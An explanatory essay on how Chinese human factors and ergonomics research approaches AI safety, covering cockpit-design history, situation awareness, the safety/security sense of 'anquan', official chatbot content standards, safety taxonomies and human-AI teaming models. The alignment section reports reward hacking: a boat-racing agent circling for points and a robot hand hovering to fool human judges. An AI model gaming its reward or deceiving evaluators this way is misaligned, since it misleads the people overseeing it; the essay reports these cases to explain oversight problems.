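# How Chinese human factors and ergonomics research conceptualizes AI safety

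## What is human factors research, and who does it in China?

Human factors research, or ergonomics, is the study of how people perceive, decide and act within technical systems, and the design of those systems to fit the people who use them. Its researchers come mostly from psychology and engineering, and they work on cockpits, control rooms, cars, hospital equipment and software. The standard definition comes from the International Ergonomics Association (IEA), the federation of the field's national societies, and focuses on the interactions between people and the other elements of a system. The American society, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), has adopted this definition and includes it in *Other Definitions of Human Factors and Ergonomics*.

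Human factors researchers in China now write a good deal about AI safety. They mostly study the person and the machine together, asking who holds authority, whether the person trusts the system as much as it deserves, and whether anyone can still step in when it fails. Alignment researchers, who work mainly in computer science, start from the AI system itself and ask whether its goals and behaviour are what its developers intended.

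### Pilot error and cockpit design

During the Second World War, American accident reports increasingly cited "pilot error". One common mistake happened just after landing, when crews of P-47 fighters and of B-17 and B-25 bombers meant to raise the flaps but raised the wheels instead. In *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology*, Roscoe (1997) describes how Alphonse Chapanis, the only psychologist at Wright Field in Ohio, investigated the problem in 1943. Chapanis immediately noticed that the wheel and flap controls were side by side, and that on most of these aircraft they were identical switches or nearly identical levers. On the C-47, the two controls were apart and worked differently, and copilots never made the mistake. As a quick fix, a small rubber-tyred wheel was attached to the end of the wheel control and a small wedge to the end of the flap control, and pilots of the modified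 planes stopped retracting their wheels after landing.

Roscoe wrote this half a century later, largely from memory and correspondence, so the story may be neater than what actually happened. The C-47 still makes it convincing, because if carelessness had been the cause, the same problem should have appeared in that aircraft too.

Paul Fitts and R. E. Jones took a more systematic approach in the Aero Medical Laboratory's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947). They collected 270 anonymous accounts of mistakes in reading aircraft instruments, each from the pilot who made the mistake or from an eyewitness, and sorted them into nine types. The most common mistake, with 36 accounts, was misreading the altimeter by 1,000 feet. Pilots of all experience levels made such errors, and Fitts and Jones concluded that proper design should eliminate most of them, once researchers knew a great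 deal more about what people need from a display. Since pilots chose which mistakes to describe, the accounts are a poor guide to how often each mistake happens in the air, but they do show what kinds of mistakes a dial can lead to.

### Situation awareness, workload and the ironies of automation

Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and predicting what comes next. The usual source is a 1995 paper by the American engineer Mica Endsley. For example, a driver whose car is steering itself sees brake lights ahead, grasps that the car has not reacted to them, and foresees a collision. A failure at any of the three steps is enough to cause the crash, and a driver can fail at the second while looking straight at the road. Xu, Gao and Ge (2024), of Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, put Endsley's theory at the centre of their account of people working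 with AI in *智能时代人因科学研究的新范式取向及重点* (*New research paradigms and agenda of human factors science*). They stress that the process is a loop, in which what people see shapes what they expect, and their goals and expectations shape what they look at next.

Mental workload is how much of a person's limited attention and memory a task takes up. In *HCI Research and Innovation in China*, a ten-year survey of human-computer interaction (HCI), Shi, Yi and colleagues (2024) describe it as the effort required for perception and cognition. People miss things when their workload is too high, and their minds wander when it is too low. Chinese researchers assess it through response speed, psychological load, attention and alertness, and increasingly through brain signals. In one experiment that Shi and colleagues report, a method recognised states such as cognitive load and alertness from less than a second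 of neural signal, with just over 70 per cent accuracy. That is impressive for so short a recording, but a car that acted on such readings could misjudge its driver more than a quarter of the time.

The third idea explains why the first two still apply when work is automated. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate what they know how to automate, which tends to be the routine part of a job. Operators still have to watch the machine and handle the cases nobody could specify in advance. They are left with the hardest part of the job and get less practice at it. They also have to keep watch through long stretches when nothing happens, and, as Roscoe remarks, people are poor watchkeepers.

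Xu and Ge (2020), in *Engineering psychology in the era of artificial intelligence*, cite Bainbridge and apply the point to AI. In their comparison of system types, conventional automation and partly autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars with some driver involvement, both still need a human operator, especially in emergencies and situations the designers did not foresee. Only a fully autonomous system, for which their example is Skynet from the *Terminator* films, would generally not need an operator, and even then they want a person to make the final decision.

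### From railway signals to spacecraft

Chinese work of this kind goes back at least to 1935, when Chen Li published an overview of industrial psychology. Zhejiang University's *Applied Psychology* (2010) calls him the "father of industrial psychology in China". By the 1950s the Institute of Psychology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, in Beijing, had an active programme. Tsao and Lee (1959), who worked there, described research on accident prevention, working methods and technical training, and took care to distinguish it from the industrial psychology of capitalist countries. In *Thirty Years of Industrial Psychology in China*, their colleague Peng (1980) reviewed studies of light signals on railways, signals in power-station control rooms and the lighting that different visual tasks require.

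In *Engineering Psychology in Marching to the Four Modernizations* (1979), whose title refers to the state's modernisation programme, Chen argued that progress in automation makes the human role more evident. Chen described a person as acting "as a host" of the system rather than as a device of it. Chinese papers about AI today insist on human control, but their connection to Chen's view may be weak at best, since the recent models take their theory mainly from American and European authors such as Endsley.

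In the mid-1980s Zhu Zuxiang led a group of engineering psychologists at Hangzhou University, now part of Zhejiang University, into the study of computer displays. Engineering psychology is the branch of psychology that studies people operating machines. *The Influence of Luminance Contrast of VDT on Visual Performance* (Zhu, 1987) tested eight levels of contrast between symbols and background, measuring how well people read and how quickly their eyes refocused. Contrast between 8:1 and 12:1 worked best, and anything from 4:1 to 18:1 was tolerable. *Effects of Screen Luminance and Luminance Contrast of VDTs on Visual Fatigue* (Zhu and Wu, 1989) found the least eye fatigue at 9:1 to 11:1, within the range that worked best in the 1987 study.

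Displaying Chinese script on screens posed a problem that Western laboratories did not have. Zhu and Shen (1991), in *Effects of Dot Matrix Size on Chinese Character Display on VDT*, compared ten dot-grid sizes for displaying characters of up to 23 strokes. Readers needed at least 20 by 20 dots and did best between 20 by 24 and 32 by 32. On larger grids, strokes one dot wide became too thin and legibility fell. Xu Wei, the first author of the 2024 paper, trained in the same laboratory and wrote a master's thesis in 1988 on colour coding for computer screens.

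In an early overview, *人类工效学* ("Ergonomics"), Liao and Shen remarked that the new field had no settled Chinese name. Several names are still in use, including *gongxiaoxue* (工效学, ergonomics) and *renyin gongcheng* (人因工程, human factors engineering). The Chinese Ergonomics Society was founded in 1989, and the Beijing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics set up the country's first doctoral programme in ergonomics in the early 1990s.

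The field has done much of its work for aviation and spaceflight ever since. Sun Xianghong, who studies workload and situation awareness at the Institute of Psychology, Chinese Academy of Sciences, helped write the method and criteria for psychological interviews of candidate astronauts under Project 921, China's crewed space programme. Other specialists evaluated how astronauts operate the robotic arm of the Chinese space station. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Human factors engineering research on single pilot operations for large commercial aircraft*, reviewed what it would take to fly an airliner with one pilot, including better cockpit equipment and support from the ground. Removing the copilot worsens the ironies of automation, because one fewer person can notice that something has gone wrong.

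### The proposal for a "human factors science"

In their 2024 paper, Xu Wei, Gao Zaifeng and Ge Liezhong proposed grouping engineering psychology, human factors engineering, ergonomics, human-computer interaction and user experience under one name, "human factors science" (*renyin kexue*, 人因科学). They compare it to cognitive science, which is one level above cognitive psychology. They argue that these fields already study the same thing, the relation between people and machines, and share the aim of making systems safe, efficient and pleasant to use. Real problems often do not fit within any one of these fields. For example, designing the moment when a self-driving car hands control back to the driver takes a psychologist of attention, an interface designer and someone who knows traffic law.

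Xu and colleagues propose the name now because of AI. In their view, a machine that can perceive, learn and act in unforeseen situations has become a teammate as well as a tool, and methods for studying tools are no longer enough. The idea had been developing for some years. Xu and Ge (2018) reviewed approaches that were widening the field, including joint cognitive systems, which treats a person and a machine as one unit. It is unclear whether the new name will last, since it comes from three colleagues at one university and the national society's committees still use the older names.

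### The main groups and where they publish

The committees listed in IEA's *Chinese Ergonomics Society (CES)* represent the field fairly well. Shen Mowei of Zhejiang University, who ran the dot-grid experiments with Zhu, leads cognitive ergonomics. Chen Shanguang at Tsinghua University leads the committee on complex systems, Xue Chengqi at Southeast University leads design, and Yi Shuping at Chongqing University leads intelligent interaction. The Institute of Aeronautical Medicine and the China National Institute of Standardization also head committees, so the field extends beyond universities. *Member Society Report* (Yu, 2025) puts the society's membership at 3,853. The society held an international conference on human factors and interaction with AI systems in November 2024 and planned another for October 2025.

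The Institute of Psychology, which is not on the committee list, remains a centre for work on automation and situation awareness. *The Role, Status, and Current Development of Engineering Psychology* (Sun, Wu and colleagues) counts both among the main areas of engineering psychology. You Xuqun's group at Shaanxi Normal University studies pilots. *近红外光谱技术在航空心理学研究中的应用与展望* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2023) reviews the use of near-infrared light to track blood flow in pilots' brains and infer their mental state.

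These researchers publish in Chinese psychology journals, mainly *Acta Psychologica Sinica* and *Advances in Psychological Science*, and in English-language journals such as the *International Journal of Human–Computer Interaction* and *Ergonomics*. The English share has grown fast in the neighbouring field of human-computer interaction. According to Shi and colleagues, Chinese researchers published their first paper at CHI, that field's main conference, in 2006, and published 42 there in 2022.

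All this makes "Chinese" a loose label, one that describes where people work and whom they train more reliably than it describes a separate school of thought. Xu Wei, the most cited author in this literature on AI, writes from both Zhejiang University and California, and in 1999 co-wrote a Boeing document on helping pilots keep track of what the automation is doing. Many of the key papers are available in English, some only in English.

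### AI safety and alignment

AI safety is work to prevent AI systems from causing harm through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. (The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security.) Alignment research, a part of AI safety, tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. Alignment can fail because developers specify the wrong goal. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an AI agent trained to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the developers used these points as the agent's reward, assuming that a high score meant a good race. The agent learned to circle indefinitely in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but it scored on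 average about 20 per cent higher than human players.

Having people judge the behaviour directly is the obvious remedy, but it fails when they cannot tell good work from bad. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which was better. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping because the judges could not see the gap on a flat screen. The researchers solved this by drawing thick lines in the scene to make depth visible, a fix that Chapanis would have recognised. No such fix is available when the work is, say, a program too long and intricate for the judge to follow. Alignment researchers call the search for ways to supervise such work scalable oversight.

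China also has alignment researchers, mostly in computer science. At Peking University, Ji Jiaming, Yang Yaodong and colleagues wrote *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), which covers training systems to behave as intended and checking afterwards that they do. The comparison between Chinese human factors research and alignment research is therefore largely between two disciplines, and some researchers in each work in Beijing.

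## What does the Chinese word for safety cover?

*Anquan* (安全) covers both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from attack or threat). Chinese authors can use it without choosing between the two, but their translators have to choose, and the choice can change what a title seems to be about. *Suanfa anquan* (算法安全), or algorithm *anquan*, is translated as "security" in the Sichuan Cyberspace Security Association's *Assessment specification for security of artificial intelligence algorithms* (2025) and as "safety" in the title of a paper in the *Bulletin of Chinese Academy of Sciences* (2025). English readers would probably expect the Sichuan standard to deal with hackers and the *Bulletin* paper with accidents. The *Bulletin* paper appeared in a special column called "Artificial Intelligence and Public Security", beside a paper on the "security" of embodied AI (robots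 and other AI systems with a physical body).

*Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) is a more serious case. Artificial general intelligence is AI that can handle the whole range of intellectual tasks. Liu, Zhang and colleagues worry about models nobody can explain, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and machines with an autonomous awareness that people cannot control. They recommend strict limits on the system's underlying values and want developers to give it human ones. This is close to alignment research, but someone searching for alignment papers would probably skip it, because the English title suggests a paper about defending AI against attackers. *The Social Security Risks of Artificial Intelligence and Its Governance Strategies* (Rong and Ren, 2023) could be read as being about pensions, but *shehui anquan*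 (社会安全), translated here as "social security", means the safety of society.

### Political content in the official standards

The Chinese government's standards for generative AI use *anquan* to mean both safety and security, and also apply it to political content. The main standard's Chinese title contains the word twice, once in "cybersecurity" and once for the safety of the service itself. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) has translated a draft of this standard and the technical document behind it. The technical document lists more than 30 risks, including some that would be on most countries' lists, such as biased algorithms, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement. It also has guidelines on answering questions about China's political system and history. Another clause requires developers to assess the supply chain of the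 hardware and software their models depend on, which is security in the ordinary English sense.

In CSET's reading, the draft standard deals with some cybersecurity problems but is mainly meant to stop AI systems from producing content the Communist Party objects to, including pornography, bullying and hate speech as well as criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. CSET doubts that companies rushing out new models will follow the rules closely.

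The final version of the standard took effect on 1 November 2025. Alex Colville, writing for the China Media Project, counts 31 risks in it, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. In a set of sample questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standard, advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power. Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Two named none and praised the government's work instead, while Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some, along with government-sponsored ones.

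Colville uses this to argue against Western researchers who think that Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety are converging. Ten of the 17 Chinese companies that signed an AI safety pledge in December 2024 had contributed to the standard, so Colville thinks *anquan* probably means the same thing in both documents. The standard certainly puts political control first, but helping to write it is weak evidence of what the companies meant in the pledge. They need regulatory approval to launch a chatbot, so they would have reason to help write the regulator's rules even if they also feared that a chatbot would help someone build a weapon.

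The political sense is also older than chatbots like these. *Development of Content Security Based on Artificial Intelligence* (Zhu and Wang, 2021) defines content security (*neirong anquan*, 内容安全) as protecting information and ensuring it meets political, legal and moral requirements. Officials writing rules for chatbots could therefore use an existing idea.

### Inherent, behavioural, process and functional safety

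The main academic classifications of *anquan* come from safety scientists, who study industrial accidents and emergencies, and from computer scientists and engineers. Human factors researchers did not write any of them, although several include ergonomics.

Ruipeng Tong and colleagues are safety scientists, mostly at the China University of Mining and Technology in Beijing. Tong's own work on workers' behaviour and mental health brings him closest to human factors. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of inherent safety, behavior-based safety, process safety and functional safety*, compare four approaches that industry has mostly developed separately:

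- Inherent safety means removing a hazard through design, so that a mistake or a fault cannot cause an accident. The British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz put the idea in a title in 1978: "What you don't have, can't leak".
- Behavioural safety means finding out why people act unsafely and changing the conditions or habits behind it. Early versions drew criticism for blaming the worker.
- Process safety means managing hazards over the whole life of an operation, from design to emergency response.
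- Functional safety means preventing unacceptable risk when equipment or software malfunctions, for example with backup components and automatic shutdown.

Their examples come from chemical plants and mines, but the categories also work for a hospital triage assistant, software that reads a patient's symptoms and vital signs on arrival and suggests how urgently a doctor should see them. For inherent safety, the hospital could let the assistant raise a nurse's urgency rating but never lower it, so that it could not overrule a nurse who had recognised a heart attack. Behavioural safety concerns the nurse, who may accept the assistant's ratings on a busy night without looking properly at the patient. Managers would watch how nurses use the assistant, ask why they skip looking at the patient, and change the training, the staffing or the screen. Human factors researchers have most to offer here,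 and Tong and colleagues list the international standard on ergonomic design of work systems under behavioural safety.

Process safety covers the period from before the hospital installs the assistant until the hospital stops using it. Staff look for hazards in advance, count missed emergencies, repeat their tests after each software update and plan for outages. Functional safety covers failures such as a blood-pressure monitor that stops sending readings. The assistant has to detect the gap and pass the patient to a nurse rather than continue as if the pressure were normal.

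An AI system can also do harm when nothing has malfunctioned. If developers train the assistant on records in which doctors overlooked heart attacks in women, it may overlook them too. Functional safety, as Tong and colleagues define it, does not cover this case. They treat inherent safety as the guiding idea and the other three as ways of putting it into practice. This helps because someone must then ask at the design stage what the assistant will learn from its data.

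Their own advice on AI is less convincing. Under inherent safety they recommend privacy law, fairer algorithms and more varied data. More varied data could remove a hazard at its source, but a law on handling patient records only manages one. Kletz's principle would suggest not collecting the records.

### Risks in the system and risks from its use

Chinese authors often divide AI risks into endogenous ones (*neisheng*, 内生), which arise in the system itself, and derivative ones (*yansheng*, 衍生), which arise from its use. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Security in Multiple-Unmanned System Cooperation*, apply the distinction to groups of drones, driverless cars and uncrewed boats. The endogenous risks concern communication between the machines, the algorithms they use to decide and learn, and the system's architecture, including whether the group can carry on after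 losing a member. Shi and colleagues divide derivative risks, which affect people and things outside the system, into public, ethical and military *anquan*. Their examples range from failed drone displays to lost jobs and people killed by mistake. Under military *anquan*, they also want China to be able to strike at the source of outside threats, which few English speakers would call AI safety.

*Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division for the models behind chatbots. It traces risk to the model's internal complexity and to its interaction with the outside world, and uses the terms endogenous safety and application safety. AI and human experts together break down real incidents on standardised "risk label cards". The researchers then grade the risks as high, medium or low with a modified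 version of DREAD, a software security method for rating threats. Here too, safety and security are not clearly separated. The *AI Safety and Trustworthiness Group* at VIPL, a laboratory at the Institute of Computing Technology in Beijing, describes its subject as "intrinsic and derivative security issues".

The division is useful for deciding who should fix what. A developer can repair a faulty algorithm, but only a regulator can register drone owners. It works less well for loss of control. Shi and colleagues count it as endogenous when an attacker takes over the machines, and as an ethical, derivative risk when the machines themselves outgrow human control. Yet they also ask, on the endogenous side, whether a group that learns by itself will develop in a controllable direction, which looks like an earlier stage of the same problem. (National policy on loss of control likewise comes under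 *anquan*, here translated as "safety": CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University, takes its description from the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0.)

Problems in how people and machines interact do not fit either side well. Suppose the triage assistant gives a wrong rating and a tired nurse accepts it. The error is in the system and the harm comes from its use, but the hospital also needs to know why the nurse believed the rating.

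### Three new disciplines for "security and safety"

Wu, Wang and Shi (2026), safety scientists at Central South University in Changsha, partly address that question in *Construction and prospect on the new disciplines*. They avoid choosing between "security" and "safety" as the translation by writing "security and safety", or SS, throughout. They sort the problems into three levels and propose a university discipline for each.

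The lowest level is the AI system itself, where threats include unreliable chips and contaminated training data. The matching discipline is Intelligent System SS. Wu and colleagues divide the threats at this level into endogenous, exogenous (attacks from outside) and systemic. Systemic threats include a breakdown of trust between people and computers, and AI that develops out of control.

The middle level is the use of AI to make other things safer, such as cameras that detect workers without helmets or software that detects faults from a machine's noise. Wu and colleagues call the discipline SS Intelligence Engineering and base it partly on "intelligent safety ergonomics". They say failures in automated driving often come from people and machines assessing a situation differently, from mismatched trust, or from unclear responsibility. Human factors research shares these concerns, and Wu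 and colleagues name it among the fields the discipline needs.

The highest level is society, where AI creates new problems such as deepfakes, fraud and disputes over who is liable when an AI system makes a wrong diagnosis. The discipline at this level is Intelligent Domain Risk Governance. Its aims include managing "cognitive and political risks related to social stability", and its courses would include content review, so it also covers much of what is in the official chatbot standards.

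For AI in a car, for example, specialists in Intelligent System SS would design the software to withstand attempts to deceive its sensors. Engineers from the middle level would choose suitable software, match it to the vehicle and maintain it. Specialists in risk governance would write the standards and the insurance terms. Wu and colleagues expect mainly AI professionals to do the design work and safety professionals to lead the other two jobs.

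To show demand for the subject, Wu and colleagues charted publications on it in the Web of Science and in CNKI, the largest database of Chinese-language research. They report a sharp increase in recent years and take it as proof that the subject will matter more and more. The increase is evidence of attention more than of danger, and publications on almost every AI topic have increased. Since January 2024, China's guide to graduate education has listed a branch called Intelligent SS under safety science and engineering, which gives the proposal some institutional support. But there is no undergraduate equivalent, and Wu and colleagues call the three disciplines a blueprint.

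"Security and safety" is so broad that the review of industrial safety covers a 2013 proposal for keeping superintelligent AI from getting out of control in the same section as helmet cameras.

### Safety by degree of human-machine integration

Six authors, including the computer scientists Cheng Xueqi and Li Guojie of the Institute of Computing Technology, wrote the *Bulletin* paper on "intelligent algorithm safety". They use "intelligent algorithms" to mean methods that often learn from data, calculate with uncertainty and reach results nobody can explain. They divide the safety of these algorithms into stages, ordered by how closely people and machines are joined, and set a goal for each. They call the scheme the TRC paradigm, after the initials of the goals.

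Trustworthiness is the goal for the algorithm alone, whose internal decisions should be reliable. The open scientific problem is how to find the "trust region" of an uncertain algorithm, the range of cases in which people can rely on it. For the triage assistant, that region might include adults with chest pain and exclude newborns.

Once the algorithm serves people, safety depends on both the algorithm and those people. The goal is then regulatability, which means that someone must be able to supervise the service. This requires a way to monitor a black-box model, one whose internal workings people cannot follow.

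Controllability is the goal when people and machines depend on each other within a larger social and technical system, and many things affect safety at once. A hospital might reach this stage when it has adapted its staffing and ambulance routes to the assistant, and nurses have adapted their own judgement to it. Cheng and colleagues want researchers to be able to detect the critical point in such a system. They present this as an unsolved problem, and it may be the hardest of the three because it is not obvious what to measure.

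Of all these classifications, the TRC paradigm comes closest to human factors research because it is organized around the relation between people and machines. But the two differ in what they mean by trust. In the TRC paradigm, trustworthiness is a property of the algorithm, which researchers could try to establish in a laboratory with no user present. Human factors researchers also want to know whether a particular nurse trusts the assistant too much or too little.

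### What developers can prove in advance

Li Guojie's later paper, *A Safety Risk Taxonomy of AI Systems Based on Decidability Theory* (2026), uses logic to sort safety problems by whether anyone can prove a system safe or, failing that, be sure of discovering that it is unsafe. Decidability theory, which began with Alan Turing and others in the 1930s, studies which yes-or-no questions a computer can always answer.

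At level R1 the question is decidable, meaning that some procedure always finishes and gives the right answer, so engineers can prove the system is safe before they switch it on. For example, a simple traffic-light controller has a limited number of states, so a computer can check them all to confirm that crossing roads never have a green light at the same time.

At R2 the question is semi-decidable, and people can only discover failures. Suppose a system is unsafe if it ever deletes a patient's record, and let F(n) mean "it deletes a record at step n". Anyone can check F(n) for a given n by running the system that far. If F(n) is true for some n, an observer who keeps watching will eventually see the deletion. If the system is safe, the observer never finds out, because as far as they can tell, the deletion could still come at the next step. There is no general shortcut, because Turing proved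 that no program can determine whether every other program will ever stop.

At R3, observation may never reveal that a system is unsafe. For example, suppose a system is required to stop eventually after every order to stop. It is unsafe if there is an order x after which it is still running at every step n. An observer can't confirm this, because the system might stop a moment later. Engineers avoid the problem by setting a deadline. An observer can see a failure to stop within one second, so the deadline moves the requirement from R3 to R2 or lower.

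Li holds that every safety problem engineering can solve lies in R1, and that the risks of present AI have not reached R3. Li therefore wants the emphasis to move from proof in advance to safeguards while the system runs, because if developers can only find failures as they happen, they need to be ready to catch them then. These safeguards include gates that hold back an action until it passes a check, rollbacks that undo it, isolation, permission levels and a person who can intervene. The Chinese abstract of *A Safety Risk Taxonomy of AI Systems Based on Decidability Theory* puts a "civilisation-level" kill switch at the centre of these safeguards. The English abstract translates *anquan* as "AI safety" at the start and "AI security" further on.

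Li's logic applies less clearly to AI systems that learn from data. Turing's result concerns programs with unlimited memory, and a trained model on its own is finite. A language model that reads up to 1,000 word fragments from a vocabulary of 100,000 has about 10^5,000 possible inputs. A computer could in principle test them all, so the question is decidable and belongs in R1, but there are too many for any computer to test in practice. The logic fits better when the model becomes an agent that runs for a long time, stores notes and writes its own programs, because its memory then has no fixed limit.

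R1 to R3 also treat safety as a yes-or-no matter, while for a statistical system it is usually more useful to ask how often it fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 per cent gives a p of roughly 3/n. So if the triage assistant handles 3,000 typical patients without a dangerous error, the hospital can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about one in 1,000. This is useful evidence in advance, though not proof, and Li's levels do not account for it. Wu and colleagues call turning unknown risks into controllable probabilities promising but still hard to do at scale.

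Such evidence holds only if later patients resemble those in the test. An influenza season or a software update could make the hospital's figure out of date. By the same formula, a perfect score on the official bank of 2,000 questions would put a chatbot's failure rate below about one in 670, but only if the questions were a random sample of what users ask. They are not, because the bank was built around 31 named risks.

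That is a good practical reason for Li's safeguards, and it does not depend on decidability. Developers can also often prove things about the safeguard that they cannot prove about the model. If the hospital's software always takes the higher of the nurse's rating and the assistant's, a programmer can prove that the assistant will never lower the nurse's rating, even if the model is unpredictable. The proof does not cover a nurse who waits for the assistant's rating before choosing their own.

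## How do the models describe a person and an AI working together?

If a nurse starts waiting for an AI triage assistant's rating before choosing one, the hospital's system works differently even though the software hasn't changed. A model has to cover the person and the AI together to describe this change. The most developed Chinese models come from Xu Wei, Gao Zaifeng and their colleagues at Zhejiang University, and are based on a view of what AI is for.

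### Human-centred AI

Human-centred AI is the design position that AI should serve human needs, extend human abilities and stay under human authority. Xu described it in 2019 as a triangle of technology, human factors and ethics. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (Xu, 2026) puts reliable algorithms and good data under technology, usable and understandable interfaces under human factors, and fairness, privacy and accountability under ethics. *Applying HCAI in Developing Effective Human-AI Teaming* (Xu and Gao, 2023) explains why all three are needed. Developers who ignore ethics will eventually harm people, those who neglect the technology will have nothing that works, and those who forget the users may build something nobody can use.

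Few people would disagree with the triangle, which limits its value as a theory. Xu, Ge and Gao (2021) acknowledge in *Human-AI interaction* that they offer ideas, goals and approaches, not a specific model or algorithm. The triangle doesn't help designers choose between its corners when they conflict. For example, a camera that tracks the driver's eyes may make a car safer while invading the driver's privacy.

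Engineers traditionally placed automated systems on a single scale, on which more automation means less human control. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the ten-level version from 1978, in which the computer offers no help at level 1 and at level 10 decides everything and ignores the person. In 2020 the American computer scientist Ben Shneiderman instead treated automation and human control as separate dimensions, so that designers can aim for a lot of both. A digital camera, for example, sets focus and exposure by itself, but photographers can check the picture on the screen before taking it and change any setting they dislike. Shneiderman's argument works best when people have time to check what the system is doing. An airbag has to inflate within milliseconds, so people can only control it in advance, through its design and testing.

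Shneiderman also objects to calling AI a teammate, because designers who think they are building a teammate may give it decisions that should stay with a person. Xu lists the metaphors Shneiderman prefers, such as "supertools" and "control centers". Xu and Gao reply that members of human teams don't all have equal authority either, and that designers can copy from decades of research on teamwork. Still, Xu's wording has softened, from AI that "will function as a teammate" in the 2023 article to AI systems as "possible collaborators" in the 2026 chapter. In *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, Xu (2025) concedes that current AI falls short of being an effective collaborator.

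### The joint cognitive system meets roadworks

Xu and Gao took the idea of a joint cognitive system, in which a person and a machine count as one unit, from Erik Hollnagel and David Woods. They combined it with Endsley's theory of situation awareness and the computer science concept of an agent, a program that pursues goals with some independence. *User Centered Design (VI)* (Xu, 2021) describes an early version of this model in detail. The person perceives, understands and predicts, as in Endsley's theory, and the AI has three matching layers. The lowest layer processes sensor data, the middle one assesses the situation, and the top one predicts what will happen next. The AI's goals, like a person's, direct what it looks for.

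A "cooperative cognitive interface" connects the person and the AI. It includes displays, speech and gestures, along with sensors that monitor the person's attention, emotions and intentions. The models describe awareness and trust as mutual, whereas with ordinary software they go only from the person to the machine. The person still leads and has the final say.

Suppose a car on an expressway keeps its own lane and speed while the driver supervises. Workers have closed the lane ahead with cones and painted yellow lines that lead traffic to the left, but the old white lines are still there. The car slows because the van in front is slowing. The driver, who has seen the cones, thinks the car is reacting to them. Then the van moves left. The car's software detects an empty lane between two white lines, so the car accelerates towards the cones.

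Endsley's three steps show how the driver and the car came to expect different things:

| | Driver | Car | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceives | Cones, yellow lines, the van | White lines, the van | The van |
| Understands | The lane is closed and the car has slowed down for that reason | A slow van is in the way | Slowing down is right |
| Predicts | The car will follow the van to the left | The lane will be free once the van has left | Nothing useful |

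The agreement in the middle row makes the situation dangerous, because the car does the right thing for the wrong reason and the driver has no cause for alarm. In this model, the failure arises between the two agents. The car missed the cones, but the driver had seen them and could have stepped in earlier if it had been clear that the car had not seen them.

The interface should therefore show the car's planned path and that the car is following the van and the white lines. Information should also flow from the driver to the car. For example, the car could slow down if it detects that the driver keeps looking at a spot where its sensors pick up nothing.

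The symmetry between the two sides may be too neat. Some driving systems use one large neural network to turn camera images into steering, and such a network may have no separate layer for understanding. The "understands" row would then describe how the car appears to an observer, which is useful for designing a display but not necessarily true of the software. Xu partly anticipates this objection by calling the framework a guide for designers and not an engineering solution.

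### A loop for each agent and one for the team

The table shows a single moment, but drivers and cars keep adjusting to each other. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023) wanted a model that covers this adjustment. In *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)*, they object that earlier models mostly reserve situation awareness for people and treat the machine as one more thing to be aware of.

In their model, the person and the AI follow the same loop, adapted from the perceptual cycle that the psychologist Ulric Neisser described in 1976. An agent's mental model, meaning its picture of the situation and how things work, guides its actions. Those actions change the world or bring in new information, and what the agent finds changes its mental model.

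Gao and colleagues then add a similar loop for the team:

1. Each agent passes on part of what it knows, mainly by communicating.
2. These parts combine into the team's understanding of the task.
3. The team uses this understanding to plan and to divide up the work.
4. Each agent does its share, and together their actions give the team control.
5. The actions change the world that both agents observe, or tell them more about it, and the loop starts again.

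In the roadworks case, the driver's own loop is stuck because someone who believes the car can deal with cones has little reason to check it, and so never finds the evidence that it can't. The team's loop fails at step 1 because the driver doesn't tell the car about the cones and the car doesn't show the driver which lines it is following. A designer using this model might let the driver report roadworks by voice. The car would then slow down and divide the work differently, for example by handing over the steering while keeping automatic braking.

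This model also differs from the joint cognitive system, in which Xu and Gao want the two agents to share situation awareness. Gao and colleagues prefer an idea from Neville Stanton and colleagues (2006), that agents with different jobs need compatible but not necessarily identical views of the situation. The driver then doesn't need to know most of what the car detects, as long as the car passes on whatever affects the driver's part of the job.

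Too much control can also be a problem. The car might steer back towards the white lines while the driver is trying to avoid the cones, or a frightened driver might turn the wheel too far. In their 2025 chapter, Gao and colleagues suggest "control locks" or compensating mechanisms to limit the damage that either the car or the driver can cause.

Gao Qi, the first author of the team model, went on to study what gives people a sense of control when they work with AI. *Toward Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a review of the Zhejiang group's work, lists four components of this sense: freedom to act, competence in controlling events and the teammate, primary control strategies, and compensatory control strategies. But it defines primary strategies as compensating for a lack of control and compensatory strategies as direct efforts to gain it. The two definitions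 were probably swapped, which would matter to anyone trying to measure the strategies.

### Shared social understanding

The first two models are about getting a task done. Gao and colleagues add a third, the shared social understanding model, for situations that depend on social cues, culture and feeling. It has three levels, and the person and the AI need to reach a shared understanding at each:

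- **Facts** are what anyone can observe, such as words, facial expressions and tone of voice.
- **Social inference** means working out motives, roles and unspoken rules. A smile, for example, means different things in different cultures.
- **Intention and emotion** are each side's response, including what it feels, what it is inclined to do and what it expects.

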